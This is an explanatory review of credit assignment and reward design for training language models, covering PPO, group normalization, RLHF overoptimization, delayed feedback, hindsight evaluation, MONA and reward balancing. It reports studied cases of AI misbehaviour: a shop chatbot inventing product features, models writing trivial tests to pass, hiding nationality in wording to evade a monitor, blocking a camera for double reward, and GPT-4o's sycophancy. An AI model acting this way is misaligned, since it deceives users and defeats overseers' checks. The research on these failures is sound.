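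Researchers developed the idea of redistributing a return, though neither RUDDER nor Temporal Value Transport became the usual way to train language models. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed return, another spreads the return evenly over the steps, and a third fits random parts of the episode as a compromise between the two. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, traces several recent methods to RUDDER. One of them, RED, estimates how much each piece of text contributed to a reward model's final score.

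### Trace decay in language models

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each token counts as a step. Trainers usually set γ to 1, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, so discounting does not weaken a reward for the finished answer. But trainers who use PPO with generalized advantage estimation also have to choose λ. With λ at 0.95, a common default, the weight of a final reward 100 tokens back is

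0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

Long answers to mathematics problems can contain more than 10,000 tokens. Unless the value function helps, practically none of the reward reaches the beginning.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model to reason at length before answering problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A program checked only the final answer. Under ordinary PPO, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell soon after training began.

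Yuan and colleagues identified two faults in the *critic*, the network that serves as the value function. Trainers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only complete answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore tend to rise as an answer gets longer, even when the answer is not getting better. Each rise counts as a small success, and because a token's advantage adds up later prediction errors, the earliest tokens get the largest undeserved advantage. Yuan and colleagues think this led the model to write shorter answers. The second fault was trace decay, which kept the final reward from correcting the critic's predictions for early tokens.

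To fix the first fault, they trained the critic on answers from a fixed version of the model, and began to train the model only once the critic's predictions were accurate. To fix the second, they set λ to 1 for the critic, so that the full reward reached every token, but kept λ at 0.95 for the model's advantages to limit their variance.

| Training method, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens | AIME problems solved on the first try |
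|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic but no separate values of λ | 29.4% |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9% |
| Group normalization, without a critic | 35.8% |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the revised PPO solved 48.8% and group normalization solved 38.9%. Yuan and colleagues also varied the λ for the model's advantages while keeping the critic's at 1.

| λ for the advantages | Weight of an error 100 tokens later | AIME problems solved |
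|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

The model did worst when distant errors counted in full. This suggests that once the critic was reasonably accurate, noise harmed the model's own updates more than trace decay did.

The evidence that trace decay in the critic caused the original failure is weaker. The version without separate values of λ scores the same as the version with λ at 1 throughout, and the two also match on two of the three other measures Yuan and colleagues report, so they may be largely the same experiment. If so, the gain from 29.4% to 41.9% comes from reducing noise in the advantages rather than from ending the decay in the critic. The pretrained critic clearly made a large difference, but all these results come from one model with 32 billion parameters.

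### The same advantage for every token

Trainers can avoid trace decay by not using a critic. Yang and colleagues report that critic-free methods now dominate language model training, and that nearly all methods use Monte Carlo returns. Under group normalization, every token in an attempt, from first to last, receives the same advantage.

A pass and an approval of the same size therefore have the same effect on the choice at step 12, but neither shows whether that choice caused the result.

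Suppose the coding agent picks the right function in half of its attempts. It passes 50% of the time when it picks the right function and 10% of the time when it picks the wrong one. In a large group, 30% of attempts pass. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.46, so a passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.53 and a failing one gets −0.65.

| Choice at step 12 | Passes | Advantage if the attempt passes | Advantage if it fails | Average advantage |
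|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right function | 50% | 1.53 | −0.65 | 0.44 |
| Wrong function | 10% | 1.53 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

The averages are correct, and with enough attempts the agent will learn to pick the right function. But in half of the attempts where it picks that function, the update makes the choice less likely. If a proxy rewarded a choice immediately and consistently, the agent could learn to make it from far fewer attempts, whether or not the proxy was right.

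Tracing a late reward back to the action responsible gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhang cites one setup in which agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per software problem. If a wrong command on the third turn causes a failure, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action in a 100-turn task is a hundredth of that in a one-turn task. The survey also describes experiments in which agents trained on a single final score fell into repetitive behavior.

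### Credit for single steps in long tasks

A trainer can find out whether a step mattered by returning to that point and letting the model continue several times. VinePPO, a method that Zhang reviews, uses the average result of these continuations in place of a critic's prediction. This avoids the critic's errors, but the compute required rises with the number of continuations and the length of the answer. For an agent, the trainer must also restore the files, web pages or other surroundings that the agent has changed.

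A log of what the agent wrote is not always a substitute. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools based on something the log doesn't record, and it always succeeds. The first tool might have worked in every case, and the second only in the cases where the agent chose it. The log would look the same if the reverse were true. Zhang uses a mathematical version of this example to prove that such a log may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt.

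Several methods published in 2026 estimate the effect of single steps with less computation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the older idea of using an episode's known outcome to reassess the actions that led to it. Such estimates can be unreliable because the outcome also depends on the agent's later actions and on chance. Two more recent methods therefore combine credit for the step with credit for the whole episode.

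*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance separately for each decision. It estimates how critical a decision was from how improbable the model's output was at that step. In tests with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

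*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with credit for the whole attempt and adjusts it by an estimate for the step. It weights the adjustment by the share of the variation in returns that comes from the chosen action. If the choice of tool explains 10% of the variation from that point on and later events explain the rest, the adjustment has a weight of 0.1. All the steps therefore receive nearly the same credit when later events are mostly random. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and the simulated science experiments of ScienceWorld.

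These gains come from simulated tasks that are much simpler than most software projects, but they suggest that step-level credit helps when the program allows for errors in that credit. The methods improve learning from whatever final reward the trainer supplies, so if the reward is for passing tests, an agent may also learn sooner which steps exploit gaps in those tests.

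## Human judgment given at once, in foresight or in hindsight

An accurate judgment that takes two weeks is too slow to score each attempt during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), trainers avoid this delay by first collecting human judgments and fitting a reward model to them. The reward model can then score any new answer almost instantly, but its score is only a prediction of what people would think of that answer.

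A judgment also depends on what the person knows when making it. Someone who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, while someone who rates it a month later may already know.

### From slow comparisons to an instant score

Trainers usually ask people for comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The trainer then adjusts the reward model's scores, r₁ and r₂, so that the formula

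P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

matches people's choices as closely as possible. If the first answer scores one point higher, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred.

The reward model is most reliable for the kinds of answer that people compared. Suppose that careful code changes in the comparisons usually came with longer explanations, so the reward model gives some credit for length. This does little harm while all the explanations are short. But training makes high-scoring behavior more common, and once the agent writes pages of explanation for every change, the score depends little on the code. Researchers use the term *overoptimization* when the score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. To limit this, trainers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behavior moves further from where it started.

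More comparisons of the old answers would not fully solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, then even unlimited comparisons from the starting model will generally leave it fitting the current model's answers less well than if it had been trained on them. Their method reuses the old comparisons, so nobody has to judge anything new. It weights each pair by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, the same kind of ratio trainers use to correct for old attempts. This gives more weight to pairs that the current model is relatively more likely to write. They tested the method on a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model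 in place of human judges. The larger model preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% of the time with the new method.

The reweighting may account for only a small part of the improvement. The method also measures the penalty from the latest stage of training instead of from the start, which lets the model move further. In a comparison with one run of each version, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights from becoming erratic, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more probable would count only 1.4% more.

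### Fresh judgments for a changed model

The more direct remedy is to collect new judgments. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collection and training with small models. In each round, a large reward model stood in for people and compared answers that the latest language model gave to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new, smaller reward model on the comparisons and used it to train the language model.

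Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but most versions improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, probably because it gave the reward model more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number, so fresh data helped too.

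The results also depended on which version of the language model each round started from. Retraining the original model with the improved reward model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept receiving fresh comparisons. They attribute this to the language model's answers having become less varied, which would leave training with few alternatives to reinforce. Correcting the reward late may therefore fail to undo what the model learned from an earlier reward.

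More recent work has found a similar benefit from recalibrating a predictor. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes machine-learning experiments and another predicts their results, so researchers can skip running most of them. With a fixed predictor, the gap between predicted and real rewards reached about 2.0 after 96 training steps. When the researchers recalibrated the predictor on real runs, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 by step 128, after a fourth recalibration.

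Refreshing labels is wasteful when the model has hardly changed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training a model to predict its own behavior. After about 250 steps, the model's responses had changed so little that new labels brought no improvement, but producing them made training take 25–60% longer. New judgments also need outside evidence, because a model and its evaluator that adapt only to each other can settle on the same shortcuts, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

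### Learning from old attempts

A late verdict on a particular attempt is difficult to use because the model has since changed. Many trainers already face a mild version of this problem. To save time, they let some machines generate attempts while others update the model, so an attempt may be several updates old by the time the model learns from it.

Training on attempts that are a few updates old seems to do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), attempts that were one update old passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. But the older attempts were 47% longer at the median, because hard problems take longer to answer, and the difference in pass rate vanished among problems of similar difficulty. This shows that slightly old attempts are as good as new ones, but not that a model learns equally well from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tested learning directly and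 found that it was slower at first when the trainer allowed older attempts.

Longer lags do more damage. *GAC* (2026) reports that standard methods lost substantial accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks when training on attempts 16 updates old. At 32 updates, training with ordinary group normalization collapsed. A method that corrects the direction of the updates stayed stable at both lags. With a lag of 16 updates, one 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% without lag. So part of the damage from delay comes from the learning method and can be removed. But the maintainer's verdict in the coding example arrives after 336 updates, about ten times the longest lag in these tests, and none of the tests had a second reward shaping the model in the meantime.

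### What delay costs in theory

Mathematicians have calculated how much late feedback harms learning in a simpler setting, the *bandit problem*. A learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its *regret* is the reward it has lost compared with always choosing the best option.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that if each option's rewards come independently from a fixed distribution, then

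regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is, on average, than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of verdicts on option *i* pending at once.

Suppose the coding agent chooses once an hour between two kinds of change, and maintainers approve 70% of one kind and 30% of the other. Verdicts take 336 hours, so at most 336 can be outstanding, and the agent loses at most 0.4 × 336 ≈ 134 approvals to the delay. That is about 0.013 approvals per choice over 10,000 choices but could be as much as 0.27 over 500, so delay matters much less in a long run than in a short one.

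The proof uses a program that stores each verdict under the option it concerns. The program runs an ordinary learning algorithm that takes one verdict at a time. When the algorithm picks an option, the program gives it an unused verdict on that option or, if none is stored, keeps trying the option until one arrives. Because verdicts on the same option are interchangeable, the algorithm learns exactly as it would without delay, and the delay only adds extra tries.

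This no longer works if the rewards can change arbitrarily over time, because an old verdict may not apply to the present. In that case, Joulani and colleagues run separate copies of the learner in rotation, each waiting for its own feedback. With a delay of 336 rounds, this takes 337 copies, and each learns from only 1/337 of the rounds. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the delay multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by √337 ≈ 18. Joulani and colleagues did not rule out a better algorithm that would reduce this factor in the bandit problem.

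Language-model training breaks several assumptions behind the additive result:

- **A few fixed options.** A language model can write a practically unlimited number of different answers, and every update changes the probabilities of many of them at once. Verdicts on old answers aren't interchangeable with verdicts on new ones.
- **Delays unrelated to the outcome.** If maintainers approve good changes within a day but argue over bad ones for two weeks, the first verdicts to arrive will be nearly all approvals. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its own analysis, and excludes systems that discard slow attempts because they can favor short answers.
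- **Every verdict arrives eventually.** If maintainers review one attempt in fifty at random, the agent needs about fifty times as many attempts to collect the same number of verdicts. Scarcity therefore multiplies the cost of gathering evidence, even where delay only adds to it.
- **No other reward.** The learner in the theorem waits for the reward it is supposed to maximize. If test results lead the coding agent to stop writing one kind of change in the meantime, it also stops getting verdicts on that kind.

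The theorem is good evidence that delay alone need not make a proxy override accurate oversight, provided the trainer can match each verdict to the attempt it judges and training lasts long enough.

### Rating advice before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, varied what evaluators knew when they judged. Their main task is set in an online shop with a chatbot. A customer considers three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about the features. The customer then buys one or leaves.

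The researchers measured satisfaction with a rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to a range of −1 to 1 in most of the results. They measured *true utility* from the purchase itself. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the requirement is 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other about 0.77.

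Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary RLHF, it judged them right after the conversation and the customer's decision. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), it was given a simulated outcome before judging. With *partial hindsight*, the outcome was limited to information such as whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained smaller models on these judgments. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO.

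| Judgments used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate judgments produced a chatbot that customers rated almost perfectly but that usually led them to buy the wrong thing. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on immediate judgments also reduced true utility in two similar tasks, about restaurants and online courses, and training on hindsight judgments again improved it.

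In a study with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate judgments and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and could keep or return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

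| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so they would not have shown which chatbot was better. The other differences are large, with reported p-values of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or lower. But these p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat the participants as independent even though they shared only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies. The participants also had assigned requirements and did not spend their own money.

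A simulation takes moments, so the hindsight judgments were barely delayed, and the trainer could use both kinds of judgment at the same point in training. The two kinds differed in how much the evaluator knew, so the experiment measures the benefit of accuracy and doesn't show any harm from speed.

The chatbot could still exploit partial hindsight, because buyers learned nothing about the products they had not chosen. In one conversation, the trained chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought a suitable product and had no way to discover the better offer.

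### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about evaluators who see the first *N* steps of what happens after an interaction. Ideal feedback would take account of all later consequences, discounted by a factor γ at each step. The missing consequences can change the difference in value between two interactions by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

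If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 18 when N is 0, about 6.3 when N is 10, and 0.09 when N is 50. The probability that the evaluator prefers one interaction to the other therefore approaches its ideal value as N grows.

The result depends on rewards having a fixed range and on distant consequences counting for little. With γ at 0.99, the limit after 50 steps is still about 120. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator chooses by the same kind of formula that reward models use, and so is more likely to pick the better interaction when the difference is larger. It covers only errors from stopping too soon, so a longer view need not help if the simulated outcomes are wrong or if the AI can tamper with the real ones.

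### Approving a step before its outcome

Tampering is the concern of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a proposal from Google DeepMind whose name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, an agent can learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get dishonestly. MONA gives each step credit only for

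the step's own reward + the overseer's approval of the step

The approval is *non-myopic* because the overseer considers how useful the step is likely to be later. But it must rest on the overseer's prediction, not on what actually happens. Training then gives the agent no incentive to set up a later trick, because no later reward reaches the earlier step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

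In MONA, overseers can take as long as the trainer likes to decide on their approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they could use prediction markets or whole research projects to judge whether a step was wise. The approval is assigned to the step itself, so there is no delay within the episode, but training might be delayed by months.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods in each.

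In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers ran each method ten times, and made the model artificially weak at the start by telling it to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

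In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its descriptions. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as a sign of low debt, but called the same finances a worry when the applicant was English. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationality labels. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and switching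 the labels made no difference.

The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that considered enough future steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for double the reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to consider more future steps to solve the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, there was a range of step counts at which it solved the task without cheating.

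The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the copy responded to it. For this reason, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, describes the choice of approval method as an open problem.

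An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy, however good, if the overseer fails to foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent would have found "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs.

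### Which signal the agent can corrupt

Hindsight fixed the problem in the shop but caused it in the loan task, because the two tasks differed in what the AI could influence. The chatbot could mislead a customer about a television but couldn't change the television, so finding out what the customer had bought exposed the lie. In the loan task, the later reward itself favored using nationality, and an overseer who checked only whether the decision was correct would have approved of the hidden message.

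MONA would not have fixed the shop's chatbot, because Farquhar and colleagues class flattery and pleasing falsehoods as single-step cheating, which MONA does not prevent. They discuss RLHS and argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to keep approval independent of outcomes and use other methods to help overseers detect such falsehoods. Liang and colleagues partly address this concern by simulating outcomes without showing the simulator the chatbot's claims. The chatbot then gains nothing by trying to distort the simulation, even if the simulation is inaccurate. This protection is weaker for an AI whose actions affect the outcome, such as a coding agent.

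Immediate human judgment is therefore not bad in itself. It is dangerous if the AI can easily sway the person judging, but waiting is also dangerous if the AI can arrange the evidence in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known chatbot failure involved quick judgments from users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

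OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

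OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Each could still have contributed to the failure. Suppose the primary reward favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.3, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 toward flattery. The honest answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 with all three.

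These figures are invented because OpenAI's account does not give the reward weights. It also does not specify whether the primary signal was slower than the thumbs ratings, or how often each was available. The episode fits the idea that a quick, less accurate reward can outweigh a better one, but it is not evidence that the better one was outweighed because it was late. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), another document on the withdrawal also describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

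Quick signals also prevailed when OpenAI decided to release the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases based on such judgments, even when the measurements look good.

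## How a dense and a sparse reward share one training update

When OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's other rewards, its training software had to turn several scores for each answer into one change to the model. How a trainer combines rewards affects which one has the most influence, even when they all arrive at the same time. A reward is *dense* if it often distinguishes one attempt or step from another, and *sparse* if it seldom does. Even a reward given for every attempt is sparse if the scores are usually the same.

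### Adding first or normalizing first

Many trainers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training method that applies group normalization to one reward per attempt. If they have two rewards, they usually add them first, with weights w₁ and w₂, and then normalize the total:

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Adding the rewards together before normalizing them loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards. The totals are 2 and 0 if one attempt earns both rewards and the other earns neither, or 1 and 0 if the first attempt earns only one. Normalization turns both pairs into advantages of 1 and −1, so earning both rewards counts for no more than earning one.

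Their alternative, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the resulting advantages:

advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

The attempt that earns both rewards now gets 2 instead of 1. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as the trainer adds rewards.

GDPO doesn't preserve every difference. Suppose three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would still produce nonzero advantages in this case.

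The order matters most when one reward is much smaller than the other. Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0.1 for an approval, and maintainers judge every attempt. The table shows how much an approved change's advantage exceeds that of a change that only passes the tests, before GDPO's final rescaling.

| Group of four attempts | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
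|---|---|---|
| Two pass, and one of these is approved | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| All four pass, and one is approved | 2.31 | 0.23 |

If the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing, approval has little effect while test results vary within a group. Once every attempt passes, approval has its full effect because it is the only remaining difference between the attempts. A small reward, whether accurate or misleading, can therefore have a strong influence in some groups.

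### Groups with nothing to compare

A reward that gives every attempt in a group the same score still has no effect under either method. If each of G independent attempts earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, all of them earn it with probability p^G and none of them does with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the reward is informative is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
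|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 28% |

A yes-or-no reward is sparse both when the model almost never earns it and when the model almost always does, because the formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p. With eight attempts per group, a reward that 99% of attempts earn is informative in only 7.7% of groups, the same share as for a reward that 1% of attempts earn.

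An average success rate can make a reward look denser than it is. If the agent always fixes half of the bugs and never fixes the other half, its overall success rate is 0.5, but no group contains both a success and a failure.

Uninformative groups are common in practice. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with shorter reasoning. Every attempt failed in more than half of the groups early in training, and groups in which every attempt succeeded appeared throughout.

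Trainers often respond to a sparse reward by adding one that varies more. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs for AMD's graphics processors and rewarded it for code that compiled, as well as for correctness and speed. They expected correctness alone to provide too little signal because the model rarely succeeded. After training, 83.5% of its programs on one benchmark compiled, but only 34.0% were correct.

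Scarce reviews create a related problem. Suppose maintainers can judge one attempt in fifty and approve half of those they judge. If they pick attempts at random, only 0.5% of groups of eight attempts at the same bug contain both an approval and a rejection. If they instead judge all eight attempts at one bug in fifty, 2% of groups contain both. Reviewing whole groups therefore gives the trainer nearly four times as many informative groups from the same number of verdicts.

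### How often a reward varies and how much it counts

In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects a reward's share of the update under GDPO. They define a reward's *advantage energy* as the sum of the squared advantages it produces across a batch. Squaring stops positive and negative advantages from canceling.

Every informative group contributes the same amount to this sum. The squared standard deviation is the average squared distance from the group mean, so within a group

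sum of squared advantages = (sum of squared distances) / (sum of squared distances / G) = G

In the earlier example, where one of four attempts passed, the squares are 3 for the pass and a third for each failure, which add up to 4. (Programs that divide by G − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation get G − 1.) A group without differences contributes nothing. If a batch has B groups and a reward is informative in a share π of them, the total is

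B × π × G

so a reward's total squared advantage is proportional to how often it is informative. With eight attempts per group, a reward with a success rate of 0.5 has 12.8 times the total of a reward with a success rate of 0.01, because 99.2% is 12.8 times 7.7%. GDPO gives the two rewards equal strength in each informative group but not across the batch.

To equalize the totals, Zheng and colleagues multiply the sparser reward's advantages by

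√(π of the densest reward / π of this reward)

The formula has a square root because multiplying advantages by c multiplies their squares by c². Here the correction is √12.8 ≈ 3.6. It is recalculated for each batch and capped at 5 so that a few lucky groups can't dominate an update.

Two rewards with equal totals can still have unequal influence. Zheng and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that the total determines how much a reward's contribution to the update varies by chance. If all of a reward's informative groups push the model in the same direction, its average push is proportional to π, not to the square root of π. In this example, the correction would then raise the sparse reward's average push from about 8% to 28% of the dense reward's.

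A rare success also has a strong effect. With the usual formula, one success among G attempts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of eight. Bian and colleagues found that such large advantages destabilized training, so they replaced each group's standard deviation with one calculated over the whole batch. This cut the largest advantage from 3.75 to 1.88. Their change reduces the weight of groups with one rare success, whereas Zheng and colleagues' correction increases the weight of rewards that rarely vary.

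Relative frequency also determines influence under the matching law, because an animal's share of pecks on a key tends to equal that key's share of the food. But matching depends on how often a reward arrives, while a reward's share of a training update depends on how often it differs between attempts. A key that gave food for every peck would attract nearly all of a pigeon's pecks, but a test that every attempt passes has no influence on the model. Matching comes from how an animal divides its behavior between options, whereas the training result comes from a formula that gives every informative group the same total.

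This difference limits how long a proxy can dominate. Once 99% of the coding agent's attempts pass the tests, the tests are informative in only 7.7% of groups of eight. If maintainers judge every attempt and approve 10%, their verdicts are informative in 57% of groups, so approvals account for most of the squared advantages. But if the agent has almost stopped writing changes that maintainers would approve, their verdicts will rarely be informative either.

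### A graded reward and a yes-or-no reward

Zheng and colleagues tested their correction on models trained to call software tools. A yes-or-no reward depended on whether the output followed a required format. A graded reward from −3 to 3 gave partial credit for choosing the right tool, the right parameter names and the right values. The main runs used four attempts per prompt.

The models learned to choose the right tools before they learned the correct format, even though format is easier for a program to check. By step 60 of 100, methods without the correction had reached at most 50.5% accuracy on a separate benchmark, which is about where they finished. Their outputs had the correct format at most 90.1% of the time at that step, but up to 97.1% by the end. Both rewards came from immediate automatic checks on every attempt, so neither delay nor the cost of checking explains the order. The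 likely reason is that partial credit often gave attempts different scores for tool choice, while the format reward rarely differed between attempts because the smaller model's outputs hardly ever had the correct format before training.

The models learned the format faster with the correction. The median format reward in training reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 steps under GDPO and 34 under GRPO. The correction made little difference to the final result, and for the larger of the two models one version of the method did no better than GDPO.

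The formula predicts that larger groups will be informative more often. In a separate test of this prediction, the researchers used groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts and kept the total at 2,048 attempts per step. As group size increased, the format reward varied within a larger share of the groups, and the models learned the format sooner. Models trained with GDPO learned it slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 or 32. This is good evidence for the role of informative groups, because the rewards stayed the same.

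### When the easier reward comes first

Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both trained models on mathematics problems with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a small model, the length reward, which was the simpler of the two, reached nearly its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness reward fell. The correctness reward later recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO.

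Liu and colleagues trained a larger model with the weight of the correctness reward fixed at 1 and varied the weight of the length reward. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to difficult competition problems by less than 1.5 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They conclude that an easier reward's weight must be small enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

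In the next experiment, only correct answers could earn the length reward, so the model no longer earned anything by writing a short wrong answer. Under GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Zheng and colleagues' results show how a reward becomes sparse as the model learns to satisfy it. With one model, GDPO and both versions of their corrected method reached 80% compliance with the length limit at step 20. But GDPO didn't reach 99% until step 111, while the corrected versions reached it at steps 59 and 66. With another model, GDPO took 142 steps to reach 99% and the corrected versions took 50 and 56. Late in training with the corrected method, the length reward's total squared advantage would have been less than 4% of the correctness reward's if they had not applied the correction.

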